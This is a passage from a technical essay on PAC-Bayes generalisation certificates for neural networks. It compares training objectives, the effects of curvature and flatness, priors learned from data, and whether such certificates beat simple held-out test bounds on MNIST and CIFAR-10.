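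Another way to picture the divergence is to restrict the prior to a region of weight space. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the region's prior probability, so 5,144 nats correspond to a probability of about 10 to the power −2,234. For the random-label network, the exponent is about −87,000. The region of good solutions is therefore "broad" only in a relative sense. Drawing networks from the prior would in practice never find it, but the theorem divides the logarithm of its probability by the number of images, 55,000, which makes the result small.

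### Location and flatness

In their slides on the work, Roy and Džiugaitė say that the size, flatness and location of the minima found by SGD imply generalisation on MNIST. A minimum is *flat* if the training error stays low when the weights change. Its location matters because the KL divergence grows with the distance from the centre of the prior.

There is strong evidence that the prior's location matters. Centring the prior at the starting weights w₀ instead of at zero keeps about 118,000 nats out of the KL divergence, more than three times the largest divergence at which the bound still beats guessing. The same change made Pitas's MNIST bounds nonvacuous. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) arrived at this centre independently of Dziugaite and Roy. It also cites evidence that re-initialising many of the weights after training has little effect on a network's predictions, which suggests that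 much of a network can stay at its random starting point.

In a rough calculation that gives the posterior the same variance as the prior in every direction, the KL divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ). With λ = e⁻⁶, a divergence of 5,144 nats allows the posterior means to move a total distance of about 5 from the starting weights. This is about a fifth of the starting weights' distance from zero, which is about 24 for the 600-unit network. If the prior had been centred at zero, the divergence would also have included that larger distance.

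The bound requires a flat region even when the posterior has equal variances, because this posterior also adds noise to every weight and the training error has to stay low under that noise. Pitas gained little by learning a separate variance for each weight, but this result therefore doesn't show that flatness is unimportant.

Pitas also distinguishes two ways of adjusting the posterior. Adjusting only the variances, with the means fixed at the SGD solution, measures how flat the loss is around that solution. If the means move too, the final variances describe the flatness around a different solution. Dziugaite and Roy adjusted both, so their certificates are evidence of a broad region of good solutions near the SGD solution. On true labels, the SGD weights lay well inside the posterior. The certificates do not directly measure how flat the loss is around the SGD weights.

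Flatness also depends on how a network is parametrised. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can change how much noise each weight tolerates without changing the function. In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued that flatness cannot be necessary for generalisation, because such rescaling can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. Dziugaite and Roy reply in the first version of their paper that flatness can still be part of a sufficient condition, which is all a certificate requires. The rescaled network would usually have a higher KL divergence and a worse certificate, but the original certificate would remain valid for the original posterior.

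### How many directions do the data constrain?

The loss may be flat in most directions of weight space even if few weights can change on their own without affecting it. This happens, for example, when the output depends on many weights only through their sum. The relevant directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

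Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that these eigenvalues are spread over an exponentially large range. They call such a spectrum "sloppy", because the weights can change greatly along the directions with small eigenvalues without affecting the loss. They summarise the spectrum by counting the eigenvalues of at least ε/(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and ε is a constant that sets the scale. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 800,000 weights, they counted about 2,400, or 0.3% of the number of weights. *Learning Capacity* (2023) interprets this count as the number of combinations of weights that the training data strongly constrain. The PAC-Bayes posterior can spread out along all the other directions without raising the loss much.

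The count depends on the choice of ε because the eigenvalues fall off gradually, but it has the right order of magnitude to explain the KL divergences. Dziugaite and Roy's network of the same shape had a divergence of 6,534 nats, which would average 2.7 nats over 2,400 directions. Making the noise in one direction ten times smaller adds 1.8 nats, so a few thousand moderately precise directions and some movement of the means could account for the total. The comparison is loose because Dziugaite and Roy's posterior could adjust the noise only for individual weights, not along the eigenvectors.

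Yang and colleagues also used the spectrum to calculate a bound directly, without searching for the best posterior. The bound was 0.32 for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, which is twice the 2017 certificate but still below 0.5. A bound better than guessing therefore does not require 200,000 steps of optimisation. They trace the spectrum to the images. The correlations between the inputs have a similar range of eigenvalues, and networks they trained on inputs without this structure were not sloppy and generalised poorly.

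Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether the noise should follow the curvature. They used a Gaussian posterior as before, but with independent noise along the approximate eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian instead of along the individual weights. The prior has the same variance in every direction, so rotating the axes does not change it, and the KL divergence keeps its simple formula. They repeated the 2017 search in two ways, computing the eigenvectors either once at the SGD solution or repeatedly as the means moved.

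| Network | Noise on individual weights | Eigenvectors at the SGD solution | Updated eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, two classes | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| 1,200, two classes | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| 300, 300, two classes | 0.169 | 0.142 | 0.125 |
| 600, 600, two classes | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| 600, ten classes | 0.287 | 0.242 | 0.213 |
| 200, 200, ten classes | 0.417 | 0.273 | 0.215 |

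Updating the eigenvectors lowered the two-class certificates by about a fifth to a quarter, and nearly halved the certificate of the smaller ten-class network. As expected, the optimised noise was smaller in the directions with more curvature. These results support the view that broad low-error regions contribute to the certificates. They also show that part of the 2017 KL divergence came from describing such a region with noise along the wrong axes.

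### What did the higher training error buy?

The stochastic 600-unit network misclassified 2.8% of the training images (about 1,540), while the SGD network misclassified 0.1% (about 55). Test error was also higher, at 3.4% compared with 1.8% for the SGD network. The search allowed these extra errors because noisier weights that are closer to their starting values have a smaller KL divergence, which lowers the bound.

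The binary KL determines how far the KL divergence must fall to offset a higher training error. At a training error of 0.001, a KL divergence of about 9,300 nats would have produced the same certificate of 0.161. The additional 1,485 errors therefore had to reduce the divergence by at least 4,100 nats, or 2.8 nats per error on average, to avoid raising the certificate. The reduction needed to offset one more misclassified image falls from more than 5 nats near a training error of 0.001 to 1.9 nats at 0.028.

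If the network had kept its training error at 0.001 with the same KL divergence of 5,144 nats, its certificate would have been 0.095 instead of 0.161, so the extra training errors added 0.066. With no training errors, the certificate would have been 0.090, still more than twice the stochastic network's test error. A much tighter certificate therefore requires a smaller KL divergence as well as a lower training error. With a fixed posterior family and a prior centred on random weights, reducing one generally increases the other.

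## Do other objectives built from the same theorem give tighter bounds?

Later objectives lowered the certificates only slightly when the prior was centred on random weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared three objectives derived from the PAC-Bayes theorem on MNIST with all ten digits and obtained certificates between 0.316 and 0.330. The weight an objective gave to the KL divergence mattered more than the inequality it came from.

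### A sharper inequality for small errors

The 2017 objective relies on Pinsker's inequality, which replaces the variance t(1 − t) in the slope of the binary KL with its maximum, 1/4. For accurate networks this is a poor approximation. Let q be the training error and p the larger true error. For any t between them, t(1 − t) is less than t and therefore less than p, so the slope (t − q)/(t(1 − t)) is at least (t − q)/p. Integrating from q to p gives

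kl(q ‖ p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p).

If the binary KL is at most the budget c, then p − q is at most √(2pc). The unknown p appears on both sides, but this is a quadratic inequality in √p, and its solution is

> p ≤ (√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))².

*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* introduced this bound and used it as a training objective, replacing q with a surrogate loss and setting c to Maurer's budget.

With a budget of 0.0512 and a training error of 0.02, the quadratic bound is 0.140, compared with 0.100 from exact inversion and 0.180 from Pinsker's inequality. With no training errors, the quadratic bound is twice the budget, or 0.102, so it shrinks in proportion to the budget. The exact bound is also nearly proportional to the budget in this case.

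The lower limits (p − q)²/(2p) and 2(p − q)² are equal at p = 1/4, so the quadratic bound is tighter exactly when both bounds are below 1/4. If the bounds hold, the true error is then also below 1/4. But a small true error doesn't guarantee that the quadratic bound is tighter, because a large KL divergence can still push both bounds above 1/4. At a training error of 0.10 and the same budget, the quadratic bound is 0.265 and Pinsker's is 0.260.

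### The lambda objective

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, had already dealt with the unknown p in another way. For any positive number λ, √(2pc) is at most λp/2 + c/λ. (This λ is a trade-off constant, not the prior variance of the 2017 objective.) Substituting this and rearranging gives, for λ between 0 and 2,

> p ≤ q/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

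The bound holds for all these values of λ at once, so one can choose λ after seeing the data without a correction. For a fixed λ, it is a weighted sum of the training error and the KL divergence, plus a constant. A Gibbs posterior therefore minimises it, as it does Catoni's bound. For a fixed posterior, the best λ is

λ = 2/(√(2q/c + 1) + 1),

which is never above 1. Thiemann and colleagues alternated between these two steps. Each step lowers the bound, but the search may end in a local minimum because the bound is not jointly convex in the posterior and λ. They applied the method to a finite list of support vector machines, for which the Gibbs posterior is easy to compute. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead took gradient steps, alternating between a Gaussian posterior and λ.

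For a fixed posterior, the lambda bound at its best λ equals the quadratic bound. The inequality for √(2pc) becomes an equality when λ = √(2c/p), which matches the formula above when p is the value of the quadratic bound. In the example with a training error of 0.02, λ is 0.857 and both bounds are 0.140. The two objectives therefore have the same minimum over posteriors, and any difference between the networks they produce must come from the search for that minimum.

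### Results on ten digits

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained two networks on 60,000 images, a fully connected one with 600 units per hidden layer and a convolutional one. They centred both the prior and the starting posterior on the random initial weights, without first training by SGD, and then made 100 passes through the data. "Classic" is their version of the 2017 objective, and "Bayes by Backprop" is the variational objective of Blundell and colleagues, the average loss plus η × KL(Q‖P)/m. All errors are for networks with weights drawn at random from the posterior.

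| Network | Objective | Training error | KL per image (nats) | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Quadratic | 0.095 | 0.138 | 0.316 | 0.092 |
| Fully connected | Lambda | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.328 | 0.073 |
| Fully connected | Classic | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.330 | 0.141 |
| Fully connected | Bayes by Backprop | 0.024 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.029 |
| Convolutional | Quadratic | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.217 | 0.051 |
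| Convolutional | Lambda | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.220 | 0.040 |
| Convolutional | Classic | 0.093 | 0.062 | 0.228 | 0.087 |
| Convolutional | Bayes by Backprop | 0.012 | 0.395 | 0.365 | 0.015 |

The certificate differs little between networks of very different accuracy. For the fully connected network, the lambda objective gave about half the test error of the classic objective, but a certificate only 0.003 lower. The lower training error required a posterior further from the prior, and the larger KL divergence offset nearly all of the gain.

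Bayes by Backprop shows the same trade-off in a more extreme form. Its network made by far the fewest errors but had a KL divergence of about 41,000 nats. The bound has to allow for the worst overfitting compatible with that divergence, although the test error was only 0.006 above the training error. Of these four fully connected networks, the one with the best certificate had three times the test error of the most accurate.

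Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their improvement partly to the sharper inequality, but their own figures for the surrogate loss make this doubtful. For the fully connected network, the certificate for that loss was 0.203 after training with the quadratic objective and 0.175 after training with the classic one. The classic objective gave the lower certificate even though both values are below 1/4, where the quadratic relaxation is the tighter of the two. The quadratic objective led to a better certificate only for the classification error, which neither objective contains.

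Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. If the spread stays the same, moving a weight's mean by ten prior standard deviations adds 50 nats to the KL divergence under a Gaussian and only about 13 under a Laplace distribution. Their experiments showed no consistent difference overall, but with priors centred on random weights, the Laplace certificates for the convolutional network were worse under all four objectives. For example, the quadratic objective gave 0.243 with Laplace distributions and 0.217 with Gaussians.

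*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* had reported a much lower certificate in 2019, 0.023 on ten-digit MNIST, also with a prior centred on random weights. Two of its three authors also worked on the later paper by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where the corresponding certificate is 0.316 and only priors learned from data give values near 0.02. The 0.316 figure is more credible because García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, reached almost the same value with a similar network. Their result is not independent confirmation, though, because Shawe-Taylor worked on both papers.

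### How heavily should the KL term count?

The capped and rescaled loss of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is a bounded version of the log-loss, also called the cross-entropy. They raised any probability below 0.00001 for the correct digit to that value, which caps the loss at 11.5, and then divided the loss by 11.5. If the correct digit gets a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one gets 0.6, the image counts as a full error, but its rescaled loss is only 0.08.

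The division shrinks the loss but not the KL term. At λ = 1, the lambda objective is twice the sum of the rescaled loss and the budget. Apart from the cap, this sum has the same minimiser as variational Bayes with η = 11.5, and a smaller λ makes η larger. The search with the 2017 objective ended with η between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Such a heavy penalty can keep the posterior too close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 600 units per hidden layer on the quadratic objective. Calculated from the published losses and KL divergences, the final value of the objective was about 0.20 for their network and 0.33 for that of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. García-Pérez and colleagues therefore minimised the objective better but obtained a worse certificate for the classification error, 0.425 compared with 0.316. Their network had a KL divergence of only 0.033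 nats per image and misclassified 30% of the training images. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had selected their training settings by the error certificate, which may have favoured runs that ended before reaching the objective's minimum.

A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a factor below 1 during training. The certificate remains valid because the final calculation uses the full KL divergence. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried a factor of 0.001 (their text says 0.0001) with the convolutional network and the quadratic objective. The test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, but the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282, so this factor was too small to improve the certificate.

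García-Pérez and colleagues explain why a well-chosen factor can make different objectives equivalent. The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the loss and the KL divergence. At any posterior, the gradients of two objectives differ in direction only through the ratio of these weights, which the factor can correct. A good minimum of one objective is then a stationary point of the other. When they tuned the factor on MNIST, three objectives that had given error certificates of 0.425, 0.335 and 0.356 all reached 0.315.

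By the same argument, the poor certificate of Bayes by Backprop is weak evidence against the form of that objective. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values of η only up to 0.1, and 0.1 gave the best certificate. A larger η would probably have brought the certificate closer to those of the other objectives.

The agreement at 0.315 suggests that changing the objective alone would do little more to tighten the bound for this network, given independent Gaussian weights and a prior centred on random weights. Wu and colleagues got a larger effect by changing the shape of the posterior, aligning the noise with the curvature of the loss.

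### Optimising the exact bound

Training does not require a relaxation at all. The exact bound b satisfies kl(q ‖ b) = c, and differentiating this equation shows how b responds to small changes in q and c:

change in b = [(ln(b/q) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))) × change in q + change in c] / [(1 − q)/(1 − b) − q/b].

Newton's method gives b, and backpropagation gives the changes in q and c. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues had already minimised the exact bound for Gaussian process regression in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018). García-Pérez and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy had avoided the exact bound because it is almost flat when the KL divergence is very large. This problem does not arise at the start of a search if the posterior initially equals the prior, because the divergence is then zero.

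García-Pérez and colleagues also proved two new relaxations. The more useful one for small errors is

p ≤ q + c + √(2qc).

For a budget of 0.0512 and a training error of 0.02, this bound gives 0.116, compared with 0.140 for the quadratic bound. With no training errors, it gives 0.051, close to the exact value of 0.050.

Before the KL factor was tuned, the exact bound gave the best MNIST certificate for the surrogate loss, 0.165, but the new relaxation gave a better one for the classification error, 0.335 against 0.356. This can happen because the relaxation underweights the KL term relative to the exact bound, which partly offsets the small scale of the surrogate loss.

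To remove the mismatch, García-Pérez and colleagues treated the classification error as a constant multiple of the surrogate loss and estimated the constant during training. With this correction, the exact bound gave an average certificate of 0.325 over ten random seeds, the new relaxation 0.329 and the quadratic bound 0.345. The difference between the first two is smaller than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.006. Tuning the KL factor still gave a slightly tighter certificate.

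*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) avoids the surrogate loss. If the weights of the last layer are independent Gaussians, the network's output scores are also Gaussian once the activations of the last hidden layer are known. For two classes, the probability of an error then has a formula. Suppose the correct class has a mean score 2 higher than the other class, and each score has a variance of 1. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of an error is 7.9%. This probability changes smoothly with the means and variances of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. For more than two classes, sampling gives unbiased estimates of the probability and its gradient. In all their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, Clerico and colleagues report better results than with the standard methods of Pérez-Ortiz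 and colleagues.

The choice of objective mattered more in García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. They used small convolutional networks, priors centred on random weights and the correction for the classification error. The table gives average certificates.

| Layers | Weights | Quadratic | New relaxation | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
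| 4 | 9,946 | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 315,722 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 12,266 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

For the five-layer network, both relaxations left the posterior at the prior, with a KL divergence of zero. Hinton and van Camp's peptide network had failed in a similar way under a full KL penalty. The exact bound avoided this collapse in the five-layer network, but larger networks collapsed under every objective. Even the successful networks got nearly 60% of the training images wrong, so they are not useful classifiers, although their certificates are better than guessing.

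García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the failure of the deeper networks to a KL penalty that grows with the number of weights. Their four-layer results support this only weakly, since 32 times as many weights raised the exact-bound certificate by just 0.02. The buildup of weight noise from layer to layer may matter as much.

### Noisy labels

A smaller KL penalty can cause overfitting when the labels contain errors. In *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) analysed a rule that minimises m × H(training error) plus a multiple of the KL divergence, where H is the binary entropy. When the multiple is 1, the rule corresponds to a Bayesian method that also estimates the rate of label noise.

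They proved that any fixed multiple can leave the true error too high, even with unlimited data. Suppose some posterior close to the prior has a true error of 0.10. With a multiple of 1, the rule's error can converge to about 0.28, which is 1 − 2^(−H(0.10)), where H is the binary entropy in bits. For the rule to match the good posterior's error in every such case, the multiple has to grow with the number of examples m, ideally in proportion to √m. If the multiple grows faster than m, the rule underfits.

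Objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds adjust the penalty in roughly this way. The lambda objective weights the KL term by 1/λ relative to the training error. If noise keeps the training error fixed while the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the best 1/λ grows like √m. The square root in the 2017 objective has the same effect. Variational Bayes with a fixed η doesn't make this adjustment. Multiplying the KL term of a PAC-Bayes objective by a constant doesn't change the growth rate.

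### Choosing training settings by certificate

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificate to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate. The usual method is to compare errors on a validation set, which leaves fewer labelled images for training.

They tested this with more than 600 runs of the convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, using the quadratic objective and priors learned from part of the data. They varied six settings across the runs, including the prior's standard deviation and the learning rate. Networks with lower certificates clearly tended to have lower test errors, and the relationship was tightest among the most accurate networks. In a second experiment, they varied only the number and width of the layers and found a similar trend.

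This selection barely loosens the guarantee. With a prior centred on random weights, the learning rate and momentum affect only the posterior, which the theorem allows to depend on the data. The prior's standard deviation does need a union bound, but over the seven values they tried, this adds only ln 7, or 1.9 nats, to a KL divergence of thousands of nats. Even a correction for 42 million combinations would add only 17.6 nats.

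The 600 runs all used the same objective and architecture, so they don't show how well certificates rank networks trained in different ways. Certificates did less well in the comparison of objectives on the full training set, where the network with the worst certificate had the lowest test error. A certificate is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing the settings of a given PAC-Bayes method, but a poor one for choosing between that method and one that lets the weights move further from the prior.

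## What is gained by learning the prior from data, and is the result more than a test-set bound?

Learning the prior from part of the training data lowers certificates far more than changing the objective does. For a fully connected network on ten-digit MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 0.316 with a prior centred on random weights and 0.028 with a learned prior. However, a held-out bound computed from the same images would have been about 0.022. A learned prior is already a good classifier, so it is not obvious how much the PAC-Bayes theorem adds to a held-out bound.

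### Splitting the data

The usual method has three steps:

1. Train a network on m₀ of the n training examples and centre the prior on its weights.
2. Train the posterior on all n examples, normally starting from the prior.
3. Compute the bound from the n − m₀ examples that the prior has not seen, which I will call the evaluation examples.

Maurer's bound applies with n − m₀ as the sample size, and the training error is computed only on the evaluation examples. The prior does not depend on these examples, as the theorem requires, so the bound holds for every posterior, including one that also depends on the first m₀ examples.

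Examples used to learn the prior can't also be used to compute the bound. If the prior takes half the data, the bound divides the KL divergence by half as many examples, so the divergence has to fall by more than half to make the split worthwhile. It usually falls by much more. In the MNIST example, it fell from about 8,300 nats to about 30. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor had already found in 2007 that learned priors give much tighter bounds than generic ones.

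### The oracle prior

A prior must not depend on the evaluation examples, but it may depend on the distribution that produced them. Suppose that a training algorithm turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S). Langford and Blum asked in 2003 which fixed prior would make the KL divergence smallest on average. The answer is the average posterior, P*, now called the *oracle prior*. This follows from the identity

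average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P),

because the last term is zero when P equals P* and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose an algorithm returns classifier A for 90% of samples and classifier B for the rest. With a prior that gives each classifier probability ½, the KL term is always 0.69 nats. With the oracle prior, which gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the KL term is 0.11 nats for A and 2.30 for B, or 0.33 on average.

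Nobody can compute the oracle prior for a real problem, because the data distribution is unknown. It is still useful in theory because it minimizes the average value of any *linear* PAC-Bayes bound (a weighted sum of the training error and the KL divergence) that uses all the examples for evaluation. One might therefore expect learned priors to be useful only as approximations to it.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, which Dziugaite and Roy wrote with three colleagues, shows that a learned prior can do better than the oracle prior. Under the oracle prior, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the weights, which measures how much the sample tells us about the weights. Let I₁ be the information from the first m₀ examples and I₂ the further information from the rest. The oracle prior costs (I₁ + I₂)/n per evaluation example. If we instead average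 the posterior only over samples that share the first m₀ examples, the cost is I₂/(n − m₀). This is lower exactly when

I₁/m₀ > I₂/(n − m₀),

that is, when the early examples influence the final weights more, per example, than the later ones. The exact condition has two further terms, because the evaluation examples may have a higher training error than the full sample, and because ln(1/δ) is now divided by a smaller number.

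The paper illustrates this with a simple model of SGD, adapted from Nagarajan and Kolter. There are 100 training examples. Part of each input reveals the label, and the other 1,000 coordinates are noise. The algorithm goes through the examples once, and at step t adds the input, multiplied by its label and 1/t, to the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights for the noise coordinates.

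Because the steps shrink, the first example contributes 61% of the variance that the training inputs add to these weights, and the first 24 contribute 98%. The final weights vary a lot between samples, but someone who has seen the first 24 examples can predict them closely. With the oracle prior, the expected bound is at least about 1.1, which is vacuous, even though the classifier misclassifies fewer than 3% of examples. With a prior that depends on the first 24 examples, the expected bound is about 0.15. The information term in the bound falls from about 50 nats to 1, while the number of evaluation examples falls only from 100 to 76.

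The paper's constants seem to contain a misprint. With an input noise parameter of σ = 8 and an added variance of κ = 4, its formula gives a lower limit of only 0.32 for the oracle prior. Setting σ² = 128 and κ = 2 reproduces both published values. The conclusion also depends on the steps shrinking. If they were all the same size, every example would have the same influence, and splitting the data would make this bound worse.

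### Differentially private priors

It is also possible to use the same examples for the prior and the bound, at a price. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, chose the prior with a randomised algorithm whose output hardly depends on any single example. An algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(ε). A prior chosen in this way mainly reflects the distribution and not the particular sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem then still holds with a budget of

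(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ))/m + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a privacy level of ε = 0.1 adds 0.0056 to the budget, the same as 336 nats of KL divergence. With ε = 1, the privacy terms alone would raise the certificate to about 0.40, even with no training errors. A useful certificate therefore needs a small ε, which limits how much the prior can learn from the data.

A single draw from a Gibbs posterior is differentially private if the loss is bounded. The privacy parameter ε is proportional to τ/m, where τ is the factor that multiplies the training loss and m is the number of training examples. Dziugaite and Roy centred a Gaussian prior on such a draw with τ = 1,000, which added only about 0.01 to the bound, and used a larger τ for the posterior. On MNIST, their bound was 0.21 for a network with a test error of 0.12, and 0.65 for one with a test error of 0.06.

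These values are not fully rigorous certificates. Sampling exactly from a Gibbs posterior is infeasible for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to SGD and approaches the Gibbs posterior in the long run. Their theory allows the prior to differ slightly from a private one, but they could not measure how much theirs differed. They also had to estimate the KL divergence by sampling. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used the same architecture with a split data set and obtained a bound of 0.028 with a test error of 0.020, so splitting is simpler and gives a much tighter bound here.

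### Results with split data

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* reports two kinds of experiment. In the first, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the weights that SGD found using all the data. The prior is centred on the weights from a second SGD run that used only the first part of the data. Both runs start from the same weights and process that first part in the same order, so they are identical until the second run reaches the end of its data. The prior and posterior have the same variance, so the KL divergence depends only on the distance between the two sets of weights.

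The best MNIST certificate from this method was about 0.11, compared with 0.46 for an earlier bound based on compression. Learning the prior from some of the data helped for all three combinations of network and data set. The certificates were looser when SGD continued to a lower training error. The paper attributes this to variation in the weights that the shorter run could not predict.

The same experiments used extra images, called a *ghost sample*, to estimate the centre of an ideal prior. Once the prior was learned from about 40% of the training data, the extra images no longer brought its centre closer to the final weights. Choosing the best variance for each weight also made little difference at that stage, although it helped considerably when the prior was centred on random weights. Most of the gain therefore comes from where the prior is centred.

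In the second kind of experiment, the posterior minimises the bound instead of staying at the SGD solution. For a fully connected MNIST network, using 70% of the data for the prior lowered the average certificate from 0.303 to 0.031 and the test error from 0.116 to 0.022. The 0.303 independently supports the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found for a prior centred on random weights. Dziugaite, Roy and their colleagues could not reproduce the 0.023 that *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* had reported for such a prior.

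On CIFAR-10, the best certificate was about 0.23, for a convolutional network with 270,000 weights. The network's test error was about 0.20, while ordinary training of the same network gave 0.16. The bounds kept improving until about 90% of the data was used to learn the prior, which leaves only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for evaluation.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues learned the prior from half of the data for MNIST and from either 50% or 70% for CIFAR-10. They trained the prior's centre with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because the prior otherwise overfitted easily. Their best MNIST certificates were 0.0279 for a fully connected network and 0.0155 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, a network with 15 layers and about 13 million weights achieved a certificate of 0.1667.

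### Would a simple test have done better?

In the 15-layer case, the KL divergence was 0.0003 nats per evaluation example, which over 15,000 examples totals only about 4.5 nats, spread across some 13 million weights. The posterior is almost the same as the prior, and the network at the prior's centre already has a test error of 14.9%.

One could therefore skip the posterior and use the 15,000 evaluation examples as a test set for that network. If its error rate on them were also 14.9%, the held-out bound would be about 0.157 at the same confidence of 0.965. This is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.167, and it applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

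The table extends the comparison to other networks from the same experiments, using the objective with the best certificate in each case. The held-out bounds assume that the network at the prior's centre has the same error rate on the evaluation examples as on the test images.

| Network and share of data for the prior | KL per example (nats) | Test error, prior centre | Test error, posterior | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound |
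|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 50% | 0.0010 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 0.0004 | 0.217 | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.226 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 0.0007 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 0.0003 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 14 published results, and the held-out bound is tighter in 13. The gap is largest for Spambase, a small data set with 1,840 evaluation examples, where the PAC-Bayes certificate is 0.140 and the held-out bound is 0.094. For CIFAR-10, the paper assumes 18,000 or 30,000 evaluation examples, but the original experiments had 15,000 or 25,000. The table above uses the smaller numbers, which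 raises the held-out bounds by less than 0.001 and does not change which bound is tighter.

The published PAC-Bayes certificates also look slightly too low. With 15,000 evaluation examples and the published training error of 0.1548, Maurer's formula gives a bound of 0.168 even if the KL divergence is zero, and 0.171 with the published divergence. The convolutional MNIST certificate has a similar discrepancy. Correcting these values would increase the held-out bound's advantage.

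The held-out bound has an advantage even when the posterior equals the prior. At a confidence of 0.965, its penalty is 3.4 nats divided by the number of examples. For PAC-Bayes with 15,000 examples and δ = 0.025, the corresponding numerator is 9.2 nats plus the KL divergence. Even with no KL divergence, the posterior would need an error of about 0.144 on the evaluation examples to match the held-out bound of 0.157. A PAC-Bayes certificate can therefore be tighter only if further training improves the network substantially while adding little KL divergence.

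This may have happened in the one exception, a data set on electricity prices, where the PAC-Bayes certificate was 0.223 and the held-out bound was 0.229. A certificate of 0.223 from 18,124 evaluation examples is possible only if the posterior's error on them was at most about 0.21, while the prior's centre had a test error of 0.221.

In these experiments, the KL penalty prevented the posterior from learning much from the evaluation examples. PAC-Bayes therefore gained little from the advantage usually claimed for it, that it does not need to withhold data from training. For the 15-layer network, training on 70% of the data gave a test error of 0.1490, and ordinary training on 95% gave 0.1413. The posterior, which could use all the data, reached 0.1475, only about a fifth of the improvement from 0.1490 to 0.1413.

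### What must a good prior already contain?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for a given prior, the best certificate any posterior can achieve depends only on how the prior distributes probability over training errors. The theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior, including those of Maurer and Catoni.

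If two networks have the same training error and the same prior probability, but the posterior favours one of them, we can split their combined posterior probability equally. This lowers the KL divergence without changing the average training error. In the best posterior, networks with the same training error therefore have probabilities proportional to their prior probabilities. The number of weights and the shape of the loss matter only if they change how much prior probability falls on each level of training error.

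The theorem does not mean that a certificate is always just a test of the prior. In one of their examples, there are only two classifiers and 500 training examples. One classifier makes no training errors, the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives each a probability of ½. They use a form of Catoni's bound,

training error + λ KL(Q‖P) + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ),

with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The best posterior puts nearly all its weight on the perfect classifier, which costs ln 2 nats. The bound is 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062, far below the prior's average training error of 0.25. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with a training error of 0.1 would give 0.155. A good certificate thus requires enough prior probability on accurate classifiers, and the prior's average error can still be high.

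In this example, PAC-Bayes improves only on a test of the prior as a whole. A union bound over the two classifiers would give a tighter result for the perfect one (0.007) than Maurer's version of the PAC-Bayes theorem would (0.015).

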